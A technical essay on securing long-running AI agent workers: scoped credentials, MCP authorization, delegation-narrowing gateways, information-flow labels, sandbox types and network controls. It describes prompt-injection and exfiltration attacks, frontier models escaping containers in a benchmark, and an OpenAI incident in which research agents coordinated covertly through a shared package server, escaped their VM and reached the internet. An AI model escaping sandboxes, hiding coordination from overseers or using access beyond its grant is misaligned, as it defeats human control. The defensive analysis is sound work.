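| Credential | What a hijacked invoice worker could reach | What the database log would show | With nobody present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Everything that any of the ten workers ever needs | The same name for all ten workers | Works |
| The finance employee's own token | Everything the employee can reach | The employee, unless the token also names the agent | Works until the token expires or a service wants fresh consent |
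| A credential issued for this ticket | What the issuer thought the ticket needed | The ticket and the worker | Works if software can issue it |

The shared account is the easiest to run, but it allows the most damage if a worker is compromised or makes a mistake. Even if only one ticket a month concerns payroll, the invoice worker can read payroll data all year. The worker also becomes a confused deputy, meaning that anyone who can file a ticket could get it to use access they don't have themselves. After an incident, the company can't revoke one worker's access without cutting off the other nine.

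Giving the worker the employee's own token solves the confused deputy problem, because filing a ticket then gives nobody new rights. But its permissions don't fit the job. Someone in finance probably can't change the invoice code, so the repair would fail. The same token might also give the worker access to the employee's whole mailbox, which the repair doesn't require.

A worker's permissions can match its work only if it gets a separate credential for each task. The difficulty is that the issuer, whether a person or a program, must decide what access the task requires before the worker has investigated it. The issuer can also grant anything that any worker might need, so it should be better protected than any single worker.

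How long a credential lasts matters more for agents than for most software. A Symphony run can last twenty hours by default, so a one-hour access token would have to be replaced many times. OAuth usually handles this with a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that a program exchanges for new access tokens. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, expects refresh tokens to become particularly important as agents keep working long after the user has gone. But a thief who copies a one-hour access token can use it for at most an hour, while one who copies the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens until it expires or someone revokes it. A short-lived access token therefore protects little if the refresh token is stored beside it, which is one reason to keep both out of the worker's sandbox.

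### MCP expects a person with a browser

Many workers reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so its rules determine what an operator can buy off the shelf. MCP's current *Authorization* text (July 28, 2026) makes authorization optional. Servers reached over HTTP should follow the text if they support authorization. Local servers, which exchange messages with the agent directly on the same machine, take credentials from their environment. A company therefore can't tell from a database product's MCP support whether the product checks who is calling.

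Where a server does implement the rules, they protect well against stolen or misdirected tokens. The client must name the server it wants a token for. The server must check that a token was meant for it, and must not accept or pass on any other. If an attacker took over the company's issue-tracker server, the token the worker had sent there would not work on the database server.

Scopes work less well for an unattended worker. The client should ask for the scopes that the server names, or for everything on the server's published list if it names none. That list should hold only what basic use requires, but each server's developer decides what that means. When a later call needs more, the server refuses it and names the missing scopes, and the client requests a new token through what MCP calls step-up authorization:

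new request = scopes requested before ∪ scopes needed now

Requesting the union keeps a client from losing one permission when it asks for another, but it also means that a worker's requests only grow over a long run. A person approving each increase might notice that a worker repairing an invoice has started requesting access to payroll, but nobody will notice if the authorization server grants increases without human approval. Clients that act on their own behalf, without a user, may give up instead of requesting more permissions, and an operator who wants fixed permissions can configure them to do so.

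In MCP's standard authorization flow, the client opens a browser for the user to give consent. An early version of MCP also mentioned a flow for machines, but later revisions dropped it, leaving no rule for when no user is available (McAdams, 2025, *Support OAuth client credentials flow in authorization*). The flow has since returned as an extension called OAuth Client Credentials, in which a program authenticates as itself. MCP extensions are off by default, and both the client and the server must support them. Zuplo, an API gateway vendor, reports that this extension is still a draft, that no client on the official support list implements it, and that ChatGPT and Claude are both documented as not supporting machine-to-machine grants of this kind. A company that writes its own agents can still use the extension, or can fetch a token separately and attach it to each request.

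A second extension became stable in 2026. It lets a company's identity provider decide centrally which MCP servers employees can use, so employees don't have to authorize each server themselves. The process still starts with an employee signing in.

MCP's maintainers acknowledge the gap and made agent identity a priority area in their August 2026 roadmap. They write that callers are increasingly agents acting for an absent user or starting sub-agents that should have less authority than their parent, while existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens". A working group on agent identity is forming, and its plans include DPoP, which ties a token to a cryptographic key so that a copied token doesn't work without the key. A proposal for workload identity federation, which would let a program use the identity its cloud platform already gives it, was under review earlier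 in the year. By late November the project had released no newer specification, so MCP still has no standard way to give a sub-agent less authority than its parent.

### What a record of delegation leaves open

OAuth has a standard way to show that one party is acting for another, called token exchange. A program presents a token and receives a new one for acting on someone's behalf. Muruaga describes two relevant fields. The `act` field names the party now acting and can contain another `act` field for the party before it, and so on along the chain. The `may_act` field restricts who may act for whom.

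If the invoice worker hands the email to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's token could list the finance employee as the person the agents are acting for and the sub-agent as the current actor, with the worker and the orchestrator nested inside the sub-agent's entry as earlier actors. After a leak, an investigator could see which agent sent the message and which agents had passed the task along.

All four parties could still have the same authority. If the orchestrator's token covers the customer table and email, and each exchange produces another token with the same scope, the chain is fully documented, but the last agent can do as much damage as the first. The issuer may choose to grant less at each step, but the exchange has no rule for calculating how much less. The token also cannot express a limit that depends on events. A scope of "read customers, send email" stays the same after the worker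 has read ten thousand customer records.

### The Agentic Principal Chain

Muruaga's Agentic Principal Chain, published in August 2026, adds the missing rule. A gateway outside the model holds a signed record of what each party in the chain may do, reduces it at every hop and checks every tool call against it. The permissions of one party form a scope

*S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*)

where *R* is the set of resources, *A* the types of action, *D* the classes of data, and *X* the pairs of action types that may not both occur in one session. Two scopes combine by the rule

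*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

so permissions survive only if both scopes contain them, while prohibitions survive if either does. When party *pᵢ*₋₁ delegates to party *pᵢ*, the gateway computes

*S*(*pᵢ*) = *S*(*pᵢ*₋₁) ⊓ *S*role(*pᵢ*)

where *S*role is the scope that the operator has defined for the recipient's role. The agents take no part in this calculation.

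Here is the hop from the orchestrator to the invoice worker, with invented but plausible scopes:

| | Orchestrator | Role "invoice repair" | Invoice worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* | repository, customer table, payroll table, mail | repository, customer table, mail, web server | repository, customer table, mail |
| *A* | read code, write code, approve change, read customer data, send email | read code, write code, read customer data, send email, restart server | read code, write code, read customer data, send email |
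| *D* | internal, customer, payroll | internal, customer | internal, customer |
| *X* | {write code, approve change} | {read customer data, send email} | both pairs |

The worker loses access to payroll because its role doesn't need it. It can't access the web server either, because the orchestrator never had that access and so couldn't grant it.

Suppose the worker reads the customer table. The action, the resource and the data class are all in its scope and its history is empty, so the gateway allows the call and records it. The worker then edits the code, which the gateway also allows. Next, it tries to send an email. Sending is in *A* and the mail system is in *R*, but the gateway blocks the call because the worker has already read the customer table, and the two actions are a forbidden pair. If the worker had sent the email first, the gateway would have blocked the read.

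Forbidding a worker to both read records and send messages stops the leak, but it also blocks a harmless note to finance. Muruaga's evaluation therefore treats internal and external messages as different action types and forbids only the combination of reading and external sending. An attacker might respond by writing the data somewhere first and then sending it internally, so the implementation also supports prohibiting sequences of three or more steps, including reading, writing and then sending internally. However, a legitimate invoice worker follows the same sequence when it reads records, writes a fix and tells finance. Whether the rule blocks theft or legitimate repairs depends on how finely the action types are divided.

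The person who starts a session can also declare its intent, a list of the resources and actions that the task involves. The intent can't widen the scope, but if it explicitly authorizes both halves of a forbidden pair, the gateway lifts that prohibition for the session. Prohibited sequences have no such exception. The intent is fixed before the agent starts, so nothing the agent reads later can change it. But in a ticket queue, if software derives the intent from the ticket's text, anyone who can edit the ticket can ask for a forbidden pair to be allowed.

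For each tool call, the gateway makes six checks and refuses if any of them fails or lacks information:

1. The caller has a verified identity in the chain.
2. The call is within scope, completes no prohibited combination and fits the remaining budget.
3. The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy, so nobody can replay it from another session.
4. A high-impact action has a single-use approval for exactly this call.
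5. The gateway can write evidence of the action to the audit store.
6. The action fits the declared intent, if there is one.

### Budgets and the blast-radius theorem

The budget in the second check sets limits on six things: delegation depth, cumulative blast radius, the number of irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains, and computing cost. A limit can fall from one hop to the next but never rise.

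For the blast radius, the operator gives every resource *r* a score between 0 and 1. Muruaga's default weights are 0.4 for how many people or systems it affects, 0.4 for how hard damage is to reverse and 0.2 for sensitivity. With Muruaga's example ratings, a customer's personal record scores 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.72, and an external email 0.78. What a party can still reach is

BR(*pᵢ*) = *R*(*S*(*pᵢ*)) ∩ {*r* : blast(*r*) ≤ β_max(*pᵢ*) − β_used(*pᵢ*)}

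that is, the resources in its scope whose score fits into what remains of its budget. The theorem is that

BR(*pᵢ*) ⊆ BR(*pᵢ*₋₁)

for every hop, so that a compromised sub-agent can never reach more than the agent that started it. The proof takes one line for each part of the definition. The scope can only shrink, the ceiling can only fall, and a sub-agent inherits everything its parent has already used, so the remaining budget can only fall too.

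A sub-agent must inherit what its parent has already used, or a worker could escape its own limit by delegating. In the invoice ticket example, if the worker has a ceiling of 1.4, reading customer data uses 0.72 and leaves 0.68, which is no longer enough to send an external email. If the worker then starts a sub-agent, Muruaga's suggested factor of 0.7 per hop gives the sub-agent a ceiling of 0.98. With the inherited 0.72, the sub-agent has 0.26 left and can't send the email either. If its account started at zero, it would have the full 0.98 and could send it.

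The theorem assumes that all parties use the same scores, that budgets accumulate along the chain, and that scopes follow the narrowing rule. All of this also assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway. The theorem guarantees only that reach doesn't grow along the chain. If the operator gives every role the same broad scope and a generous budget, the last agent can reach as much as the first. The theorem also applies only within a single chain. Ten workers on ten tickets have ten separate chains, and the theorem doesn't limit what they could do together.

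A second theorem covers the prohibited combinations. If every forbidden outcome requires some pair of actions, and *X* contains such a pair for each outcome, then no sequence of permitted calls can produce any of them. This holds only if the operator has identified every forbidden outcome, *X* stays fixed during the session, and the gateway checks one call at a time. If the gateway checked two calls at once, one sub-agent could read while another sends, and both checks would pass because neither call was in the history yet.

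The history also ends with the session. Muruaga's tests include an attack that reads data in one session and sends it in another, and the system allows it. This is a serious gap for a ticket queue whose workers can file tickets, because one worker could copy customer records into a new ticket and a worker in another session could email them out without opening the customer table.

### Attacks put straight into the run

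Muruaga's evaluation has 3,154 instances, including 1,054 from InjecAgent (a benchmark of hostile instructions in tool results) and 400 from ASB. In the most informative part, Muruaga took 609 task-attack pairs from AgentDojo, let the agent make its first legitimate call, and then inserted the benchmark's attack call into the run as if the model had chosen it.

| Attack type on AgentDojo | Success without the system | Success with it |
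|---|---|---|
| Sending out data or money, in each of four domains | 75–100% | 0% |
| Destruction, such as deleting files | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as creating calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

In an ordinary test, an attack may fail because the model ignored it, so the failure is weak evidence about the permissions. Inserting the call directly makes the zeros independent of the model's judgment, so a more persuasive attack or a weaker model would not change what happens to that particular call.

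The method covers one known call at one point in the run, so it doesn't represent an attacker who spreads the work over many innocent-looking steps or learns from refusals. Muruaga also designed 43 attack variants to evade the rules, and the gateway stopped every one that aimed at a forbidden outcome except the split session. But Muruaga wrote both those attacks and each domain's restrictions, which no outside team has tried to break. The restrictions also don't stop an attacker who finds a harmful outcome that nobody listed.

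An incomplete list of prohibited pairs can let attacks through. On InjecAgent, all 544 attempts to steal data failed with the full list, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed a single pair. On ASB, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because the classifier had labeled two export tools as "write" instead of "send external". One wrong entry among a company's tools could also let attacks through.

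Other attacks succeed even against a perfect list of permitted actions. In 60.4% of InjecAgent's 510 cases of direct harm, the attack still worked because one permitted action was enough to do the damage. The gateway allows an email to finance with a false account number, or a refund of the wrong amount. Limits on arguments, such as Progent's, are the natural complement to the list, as Muruaga also says.

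### Labels that follow the information

A company with hundreds of tools may not want to write rules for each role and task. Under mandatory access control, an administrator instead labels everything in the system and sets general rules based on those labels. Users and programs can't override the rules. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents in a framework called SEAgent.

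SEAgent labels each tool by what it acts on, the kind of operation it performs, how sensitive that operation is, and how private and trustworthy its results are. It gives agents and document databases similar labels. While the system runs, SEAgent keeps a graph of how information has flowed between them, and it checks the graph for forbidden paths before each tool call. One rule blocks a write or execute tool of moderate or high sensitivity if information from an unfiltered external source has reached it. Another blocks an untrusted agent from using any tool above low sensitivity, whether it calls the tool itself or gets a trusted agent to call it.

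Ji and colleagues illustrate the second rule with a smart home. A third-party search agent carries a hidden instruction to ask the lock agent to open the front door. The search agent has no access to the lock, but in the unprotected system the lock agent obeys. SEAgent blocks the path from the search agent through the lock agent to the door, so the call fails. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem between two agents. Per-tool rules for the lock agent alone wouldn't catch it, because that agent needs permission to open the door.

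The first rule would be strict on the invoice ticket. If the company has rated code changes as moderately sensitive, the worker can no longer change the code after it looks up an error message on a public web page. SEAgent clears the graph once the agent stops calling tools, and restores only the connections behind the earlier material that it carries forward. In Symphony, the graph would be cleared at the end of a turn, which may last an hour.

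With SEAgent, no attack succeeded on InjecAgent or AgentDojo, while 39.14% succeeded against an unprotected agent. The evidence for multi-agent systems is much weaker. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks between agents and relied on the smart-lock case. They measured speed and task success on ordinary multi-agent work with the labels and policies switched off, so the results don't show how often the rules would interfere with that work.

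They also assume that tools are trustworthy and that agents overstep only when an attacker prompts them, so they don't account for a tampered library or a worker that picks up an administrator's password on its own initiative. SEAgent probably wouldn't stop such a worker, because it allows any call that matches no rule. Progent and Muruaga's gateway refuse such calls.

### What narrow permissions cost

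An agent is useful because it can find its own way to a goal, so a worker with few permissions could plausibly fail at most of its tasks. These systems make it possible to measure how often this happens.

Muruaga measured how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished the user's task in 949 AgentDojo runs. With every rule in force, the completion rate was 13.9 percentage points lower when every action that needed approval was refused, and 8.6 points lower when a simulated person approved those actions. The larger figure applies to a system left unattended overnight, because no one is there to approve anything, although Muruaga emphasizes the smaller one. The 5.3-point difference is work that might be completed if someone approves the actions in the morning.

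| AgentDojo domain | Tasks completed without limits | With every rule in force |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 96.2% | 81.5% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Slack messages | 73.0% | 56.5% |

Shi and colleagues report that Progent caused almost no loss in task completion, in tests that mostly used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Muruaga ran an earlier version of Progent with hand-written policies on the same model as the Principal Chain. Both systems stopped every attack, and Progent completed slightly more tasks, 59.7% against 58.8% in banking and 88.5% against 86.7% in office work. Progent's completion rates were still about eight or nine points below Muruaga's figures for an agent without limits. The two setups differed somewhat, but the comparison suggests that Progent also reduces task completion, and that most of the Principal Chain's loss has little to do with delegation.

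SEAgent raised few false alarms on API-Bank, a set of everyday tool tasks. It blocked no legitimate task that needed one or two tools and 5.13% of those that needed three or more. Both false alarms involved an agent that consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove these false alarms but give attackers a way in, since anyone can edit it. In a separate test with SEAgent's memory component switched on, the overall drop in correct calls was modest, as Ji and colleagues say, but correct calls in two-tool tasks fell from 74.39% to 50.00%. Tasks with one tool or with three or more did slightly better than before.

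Coarse separation can reduce accuracy far more. IsolateGPT, an earlier design that isolates each tool, got 37.32% of calls right on API-Bank's two-tool tasks, against 79.27% for an unprotected agent. The objection therefore has some force against isolating tools, but much less against rules that consider arguments and history. The checks themselves are fast, taking under a millisecond per call in Muruaga's gateway and less than six milliseconds on average in SEAgent.

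Setting the rules also takes people's time. Muruaga needed three to nine prohibited pairs for each domain and up to eight longer sequences, which people could work out in an afternoon. For SEAgent, a model proposed the labels and people corrected them. Neither example includes the time needed to keep the rules current as tools change.

All of these measurements come from benchmarks whose tasks are much shorter than a night's work. A longer run is more likely to need a permission that nobody foresaw, so the loss on real tickets could be larger. It could also be smaller, because a company can correct its rules, but only if someone learns which tickets fail. If the invoice worker lacks a permission and leaves its ticket "In Progress", Symphony will dispatch the ticket again with the same permissions, and the next worker will fail at the same step.

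## Isolating workers, credentials and networks

Permission rules in a harness or gateway don't cover the programs that a worker writes and runs on a coding ticket. These programs can read any file and open any connection that their environment allows. If the invoice worker's test script can find the database password, it can query the customer table without making a tool call that a gateway could check. Isolation limits what such a script can reach.

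### Why Anthropic gave up the single container

Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, at first ran each session in a single container that held the harness, the files and the code Claude wrote. A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but the program still uses the host machine's kernel. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the single container let Claude edit files directly and meant engineers didn't have to design interfaces between the parts.

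However, the session existed only in its container, so a container failure destroyed the session too. Stuck sessions were also hard to diagnose. Engineers could watch a stream of events, but a harness bug, a dropped network packet and a dead container all looked the same in it. To find the cause, they had to open a shell inside the container. Because the container often held customers' data, they effectively couldn't debug stuck sessions.

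The container also held credentials, so an injected instruction only had to get Claude to read its own environment. An attacker who got the tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. Narrower tokens would have reduced the damage, but Anthropic didn't want to rely on them. Choosing a scope means guessing what a model can't do with a limited token, and that guess becomes less reliable as models improve.

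### Session log, harness and sandbox

The design that Anthropic described in April 2026 separates three parts:

- The session is an append-only log of every event in the run. It sits outside the other two parts.
- The harness writes each event to the log and keeps nothing that it would need after a crash.
- The sandbox is where Claude's code runs and where Claude edits files.

The harness treats the sandbox like any other tool. It sends a name and an input, and gets back text:

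execute(name, input) → string

If the invoice worker's sandbox fails during a test, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude. The harness can then have a new sandbox built from a standard recipe if Claude retries the call. If the harness itself crashes, a new one uses the session's ID to fetch the log and resumes from the last event. The log can't restore files that existed only in the failed sandbox. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the service also stores the sandbox's state and saves a checkpoint of the container when a session goes idle.

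Claude can now start reasoning before a sandbox exists, which cut the wait for the first output by about 60% at the median and by over 90% at the 95th percentile. Every session used to wait for a container, even if it never ran code, so part of the gain comes from sessions that now skip that step. A few seconds hardly matter for a ticket that runs overnight, but the figures show that separating reasoning from the sandbox need not slow an agent down.

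The sandbox and the harness can also run in different places. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a setup in which the customer hosts the sandbox on its own infrastructure or with a provider such as Cloudflare or Vercel, while Anthropic runs the harness. The customer's own network rules and audit logs then cover the code that Claude runs. Anthropic says that files and repositories stay inside the customer's perimeter. But any tool output that Claude reads must go to the harness, so if the invoice worker prints a customer record, that record would leave the company.

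Jing and colleagues group Managed Agents with several research designs that also separate planning from execution. Many commercial platforms don't separate the two. *Tide* (2026) describes hosted platforms that give each agent its own small virtual machine, which contains the harness, the workspace and the tools. This protects other customers from the agent, but the harness still runs on the same machine as any code the agent writes.

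### Keeping tokens out of the sandbox

Anthropic uses two methods to keep credentials away from the code Claude runs. The first binds a credential to a resource. When the service prepares a sandbox, it uses the repository's access token to copy the code in and set up the connection back to the repository. Claude can then fetch and submit changes without handling the token. The protection depends on where the token is stored. In an ordinary Git setup, a token in the connection settings is stored in a file that any program in the sandbox can read. By June, Anthropic was describing GitHub tokens as part of its second method.

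The second method keeps credentials in a vault outside the sandbox. When Claude calls an MCP tool, the call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from the vault and contacts the outside service. Neither the sandbox nor the harness ever has the credential. Vercel's sandboxes handle ordinary network traffic similarly, using a firewall that adds credentials to requests as they leave.

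On the invoice ticket, a malicious library that searched the sandbox for passwords would find none. But as with Symphony's Linear tool, an attacker who controlled the worker could use the company's access until the session ended, so the worker's requests still need limits.

### What each kind of sandbox shares with its host

The weakest way to separate workers is to give each one its own directory, as Symphony does for each ticket. *WeaveMX* (Lukasiewycz, 2026) adds declared inputs and outputs for each worker and a tool server that checks file paths against them. This keeps well-behaved workers from overwriting each other's files. But the checks apply only to requests that go through the tool server. Like Symphony's, they don't restrict programs started from a shell, so a directory for each task is not a security boundary.

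An operating system can enforce stricter limits. Before it runs untrusted code, a Linux process can give up access to most files, the network and many system calls, which are the requests that programs make to the kernel. *Sandlock* (2026) uses these features to build a sandbox without administrator rights. It is meant to start in under 10 milliseconds, since setting up a container seems excessive for a Python call that takes 50 milliseconds. But the sandboxed code still uses the host's kernel, as does code in a container. *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that a kernel bug in one container therefore affects all the containers that share that kernel.

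gVisor places a second kernel, which is itself an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It handles most system calls itself and passes only a few on. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), an agent deployment for healthcare, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and slowed sequential file reads by about 20 to 40%. The agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each model response anyway. Compatibility may be a bigger problem for coding agents, because some build tools depend on details of the real kernel.

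A micro virtual machine, or microVM, runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. Firecracker, the best-known program for running them, starts one in a few hundred milliseconds. Much of the delay in starting any sandbox comes from downloading software and loading packages. *Readie* (2026) got sandboxes ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds by restoring saved snapshots.

| Barrier | What the worker shares with the host | Cost | What it fails to contain |
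|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directory | Kernel, user account, network and other files | Almost none | Any program that opens a path outside the directory |
| Operating-system restrictions | Kernel, plus whatever the rules allow | A few milliseconds to start | Kernel flaws and gaps in the rules |
| Container | Kernel | Building and loading an image | Kernel flaws and careless settings |
| gVisor | A small part of the kernel | Slower file access, some incompatible tools | Flaws in gVisor or in the calls it passes on |
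| MicroVM | The hardware and the program that runs the virtual machine | A few tenths of a second and memory for a second kernel | Flaws in that program |

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products in May 2026: gVisor; Daytona, which uses containers; and E2B, microsandbox and Arrakis, which use microVMs. The comparison assumes a company that runs untrusted code on its own machines, as the invoice company does. Daytona's container had access to all of the kernel's 400 or more system calls, while gVisor could pass on at most 84 and Firecracker, which E2B uses, could make only 55. This matters because the Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws over two years, while none of the five sandbox engines had more than four. Code in a container can exploit any of those kernel flaws that an ordinary program could reach.

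The type of sandbox alone doesn't determine how well it isolates code, though. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also checked 14 kernel features that attackers have exploited. Code could reach five of them in gVisor, seven in E2B, 11 in both Daytona and microsandbox, and 12 in Arrakis. Two of the three microVM products, microsandbox and Arrakis, thus did no better than Daytona, the container. The count probably makes those two look worse than they are, because code that can reach a feature can't necessarily exploit it, and code in a microVM mostly interacts with the microVM's own kernel.

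Old versions are a more definite problem. Arrakis had used the same version of its engine for at least 471 days, through 12 newer releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. E2B's default version for self-hosting was 399 days old and lacked the fix for a flaw that might let code escape the virtual machine. Daytona's default installation had all the recent fixes. An operator who never updates a microVM may lose much of the isolation it was supposed to provide.

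Experts also disagree about the ranking. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor below Kata Containers, which run each container in a lightweight virtual machine, because the host still handles some of gVisor's system calls. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to give an overall ranking.

### How containers hold up against frontier models

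In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether models can get out of containers. They built 18 tasks, each of which places a model in a container with a known weakness, such as a careless setting or an unpatched kernel flaw. The model is told to escape but not what the weakness is. A virtual machine surrounds the container, so an escape does no harm.

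With 2.5 million tokens per run, GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. No model solved any task in the two hardest of the five difficulty grades. Within two months of publication, Claude Mythos Preview had escaped at least once on every task. It had 100 million tokens per run, forty times as many, so the improvement reflects both a larger budget and a better model. In the original tests, success rose steadily with the number of tokens. The larger budget may be more realistic for an unattended worker, because an orchestrator that retries without limit can supply a great many tokens.

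Every container in the benchmark had a known weakness, the models were told to look for it, and nobody was monitoring them. The results therefore don't show that a model could escape from a container without known weaknesses. But careful configuration is hard even for specialists. While Marchand and colleagues were developing the tasks, models found four ways to escape that the designers hadn't intended.

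They advise treating plain Docker, the most widely used container software, as insufficient by default. They cite the National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends at least a virtual machine, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges. This seems right for a ticket queue, because an extra half-second at startup is trivial for a worker that runs for hours. Work that needs a graphics processor may be an exception. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) uses a virtual machine for full isolation but falls back on containers for these jobs, because giving a virtual machine direct access to the graphics processor was too cumbersome.

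The benchmark excludes attacks on virtual machines themselves, so it has no comparable figure for microVMs. Operators should also plan for the inner barrier to fail. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's research agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their test sandbox, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident. The company's network controls then blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet.

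### What current agents isolate

Pirch and colleagues examined four agents: OpenClaw, the security-focused IronClaw, the minimal Nanobot, and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. They tested each agent against whichever of 16 attacks applied to it, using the recommended default settings where possible.

| | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation between tasks, tools and users | None | None | None | None |
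| Sandboxing | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Network filtering | None | Partial | None | Full |
| Protected logs | None | None | None | Partial |
| Attacks that succeeded | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

NemoClaw has the most complete sandbox and network filter, yet more attacks succeeded against it than against IronClaw or Nanobot. Its sandbox blocked four of the five attacks on the host and the agent's own configuration. But a sandbox around a whole agent doesn't protect the people who share the agent from each other, and most of the successful attacks took place inside it, where one user could read another's conversation and one add-on could read another's files.

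All four put the data that successive tools return into the same prompt, so hostile output from one tool can affect how the agent uses the next. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call only the data it needs, but they found no agent that does so.

Some sandboxes confine only some of an agent's tools. IronClaw confines those the agent calls directly but not those it reaches through an MCP server, and the Codex sandbox covers only the shell.

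These are personal assistants that serve several people over chat. A ticket queue can avoid some of their problems by starting a new worker in a new sandbox for each ticket. Managed Agents gives every session its own sandbox, whereas Symphony reuses the ticket's workspace.

### Where a worker can connect

A network rule can stop stolen data from leaving even after the sandbox fails, if the worker can't change the rule. A strict rule denies every connection by default and allows exceptions. In *Steerability via constraints*, firewall rules direct the agent's web traffic to a single proxy and reject nearly everything else. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) proposes running a similar proxy outside the worker and storing its list of permitted destinations with the orchestrator, where the worker can't edit it.

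The invoice worker's list could contain only the company's code host, a source of software packages and the proxy for its database and email tools. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, as in Managed Agents, the sandbox doesn't need to connect to the model provider.

Most allowlists name domains, which is often too coarse. A company and an attacker may both have accounts on the same code host, and a rule that allows the host allows uploads to either account. *Sandlock* can set rules for the type of web request and the path, so an operator could let a worker read from one repository but not post to others. For encrypted traffic, the component that enforces such a rule must be able to read the contents of the connection.

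Even when a network filter works, unauthorized messages can leave through a service it allows. Pirch and colleagues found that NemoClaw blocked requests to arbitrary websites but, like the other three agents, still sent unauthorized messages to outsiders. They recommend applying the same limits to web browsing, email, chat, shell commands and add-ons, since an attacker will use whichever one is open. The network filter detects only the connection to the company's own mail service, so the invoice worker still needs its rule on email recipients.

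Coding workers frequently install libraries, but connecting the workers to public registries would expose them to much of the internet. The usual solution is a package mirror, an internal server that fetches packages and passes them on. OpenAI's research environment used one built with Artifactory. Some tasks could also read web pages through a cache with centrally enforced rules.

With a mirror, the workers have no outside connections, but the mirror still needs one, so it is another possible confused deputy. If a flaw lets a worker choose where the mirror connects, the worker gains the mirror's access to the internet. This happened at OpenAI, where the agents reached the internet mainly through flaws in Artifactory.

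### Services that connect workers

Workers in separate sandboxes are isolated only if they share no service where one can store data that another can read. Such a service connects them, whatever its intended purpose. Stronger sandboxes don't prevent this, because the operator has allowed both workers to use the service.

OpenAI had given its research agents a shared credential for installing packages from Artifactory, a package server, but the credential also let them write to it. In May 2026, an agent in a training run couldn't get a protein database file it needed. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the server as a message board across separate runs. No attacker was involved, and the agents didn't need a software flaw to communicate this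 way. Later that month, information from the board helped agents reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory.

In early July, OpenAI took the server offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests that agents could make. Closing the known routes one at a time worked only briefly. Two days later, agents had found a new way to leave notes in an internal Artifactory server. They soon found another flaw that gave them internet access, which led to the break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. The agents were in a research environment without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products.

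OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then removed potentially vulnerable shared services and required stronger sandboxes for code that models write. It designed the new network controls so that one compromised workload or supporting service does not by itself open a path to the internet. OpenAI paused many research tasks until they met the new requirements, and a significant number were still waiting in mid-August.

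The invoice company's workers share more services than it might expect. They can all write to the issue tracker and the code repository, and perhaps to a build cache. The company can make the package mirror read-only for workers and give each run its own cache. In *Steerability via constraints*, the agent similarly gets a read-only view of the original repository, makes its own copy and can't write back. But a company can't remove every connection, because workers have to deliver their results and the tracker exists to coordinate work. Carlini's agents used such a connection usefully, claiming tasks through a shared Git folder. For services that must stay shared, the operator can only limit what each worker may write and who reads it.

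Memory that persists between runs is also a shared service, though the runs happen at different times. Managed Agents has an optional feature called Dreaming, which reviews past sessions and saves what seems useful for later ones. If a hostile customer complaint influenced what it saved, it could affect tickets unrelated to that customer. Pasquini and colleagues recommend sharing as little memory as possible between operations, since they know of no reliable automatic check for harmful entries. Jing and colleagues add that damage is much harder to reverse once it has spread through shared memory.

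### An orchestrator with few tools

The orchestrator is the most valuable target because it starts the workers, holds or controls access to secrets, and often runs with broad rights on its machine. Pasquini and colleagues studied twelve open-source agents that test the security of other systems. In ten of them, an attacker who controlled the system under test could gain some form of access to the operator's machine through the agent. Three of the twelve had no sandbox, and in several others the orchestrator trusted requests or files from the worker.

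Their proposed design assumes that an attacker will eventually run code in the worker, and tries to make that harmless to everything else. The worker holds no secrets and has as few system privileges as possible. It has its own network segment and shares no directories with the orchestrator. Two channels remain between them:

- Commands go to the worker and their output comes back. The orchestrator must treat the output as hostile data and never pass it to anything that could execute it.
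- Finished files come back through a dedicated transfer tool into an isolated directory, where software or a person can inspect them before anyone uses them.

Pasquini and colleagues also want orchestration to be "tool-free (as much as possible)", with all computation delegated to workers. Their example is a seemingly harmless tool that saves a report on the orchestrator's machine under a name the model chooses. If the tool doesn't check the name, a misled model could overwrite one of the orchestrator's own files. Each tool that runs there is another way for text from a worker to affect the machine that controls all the workers.

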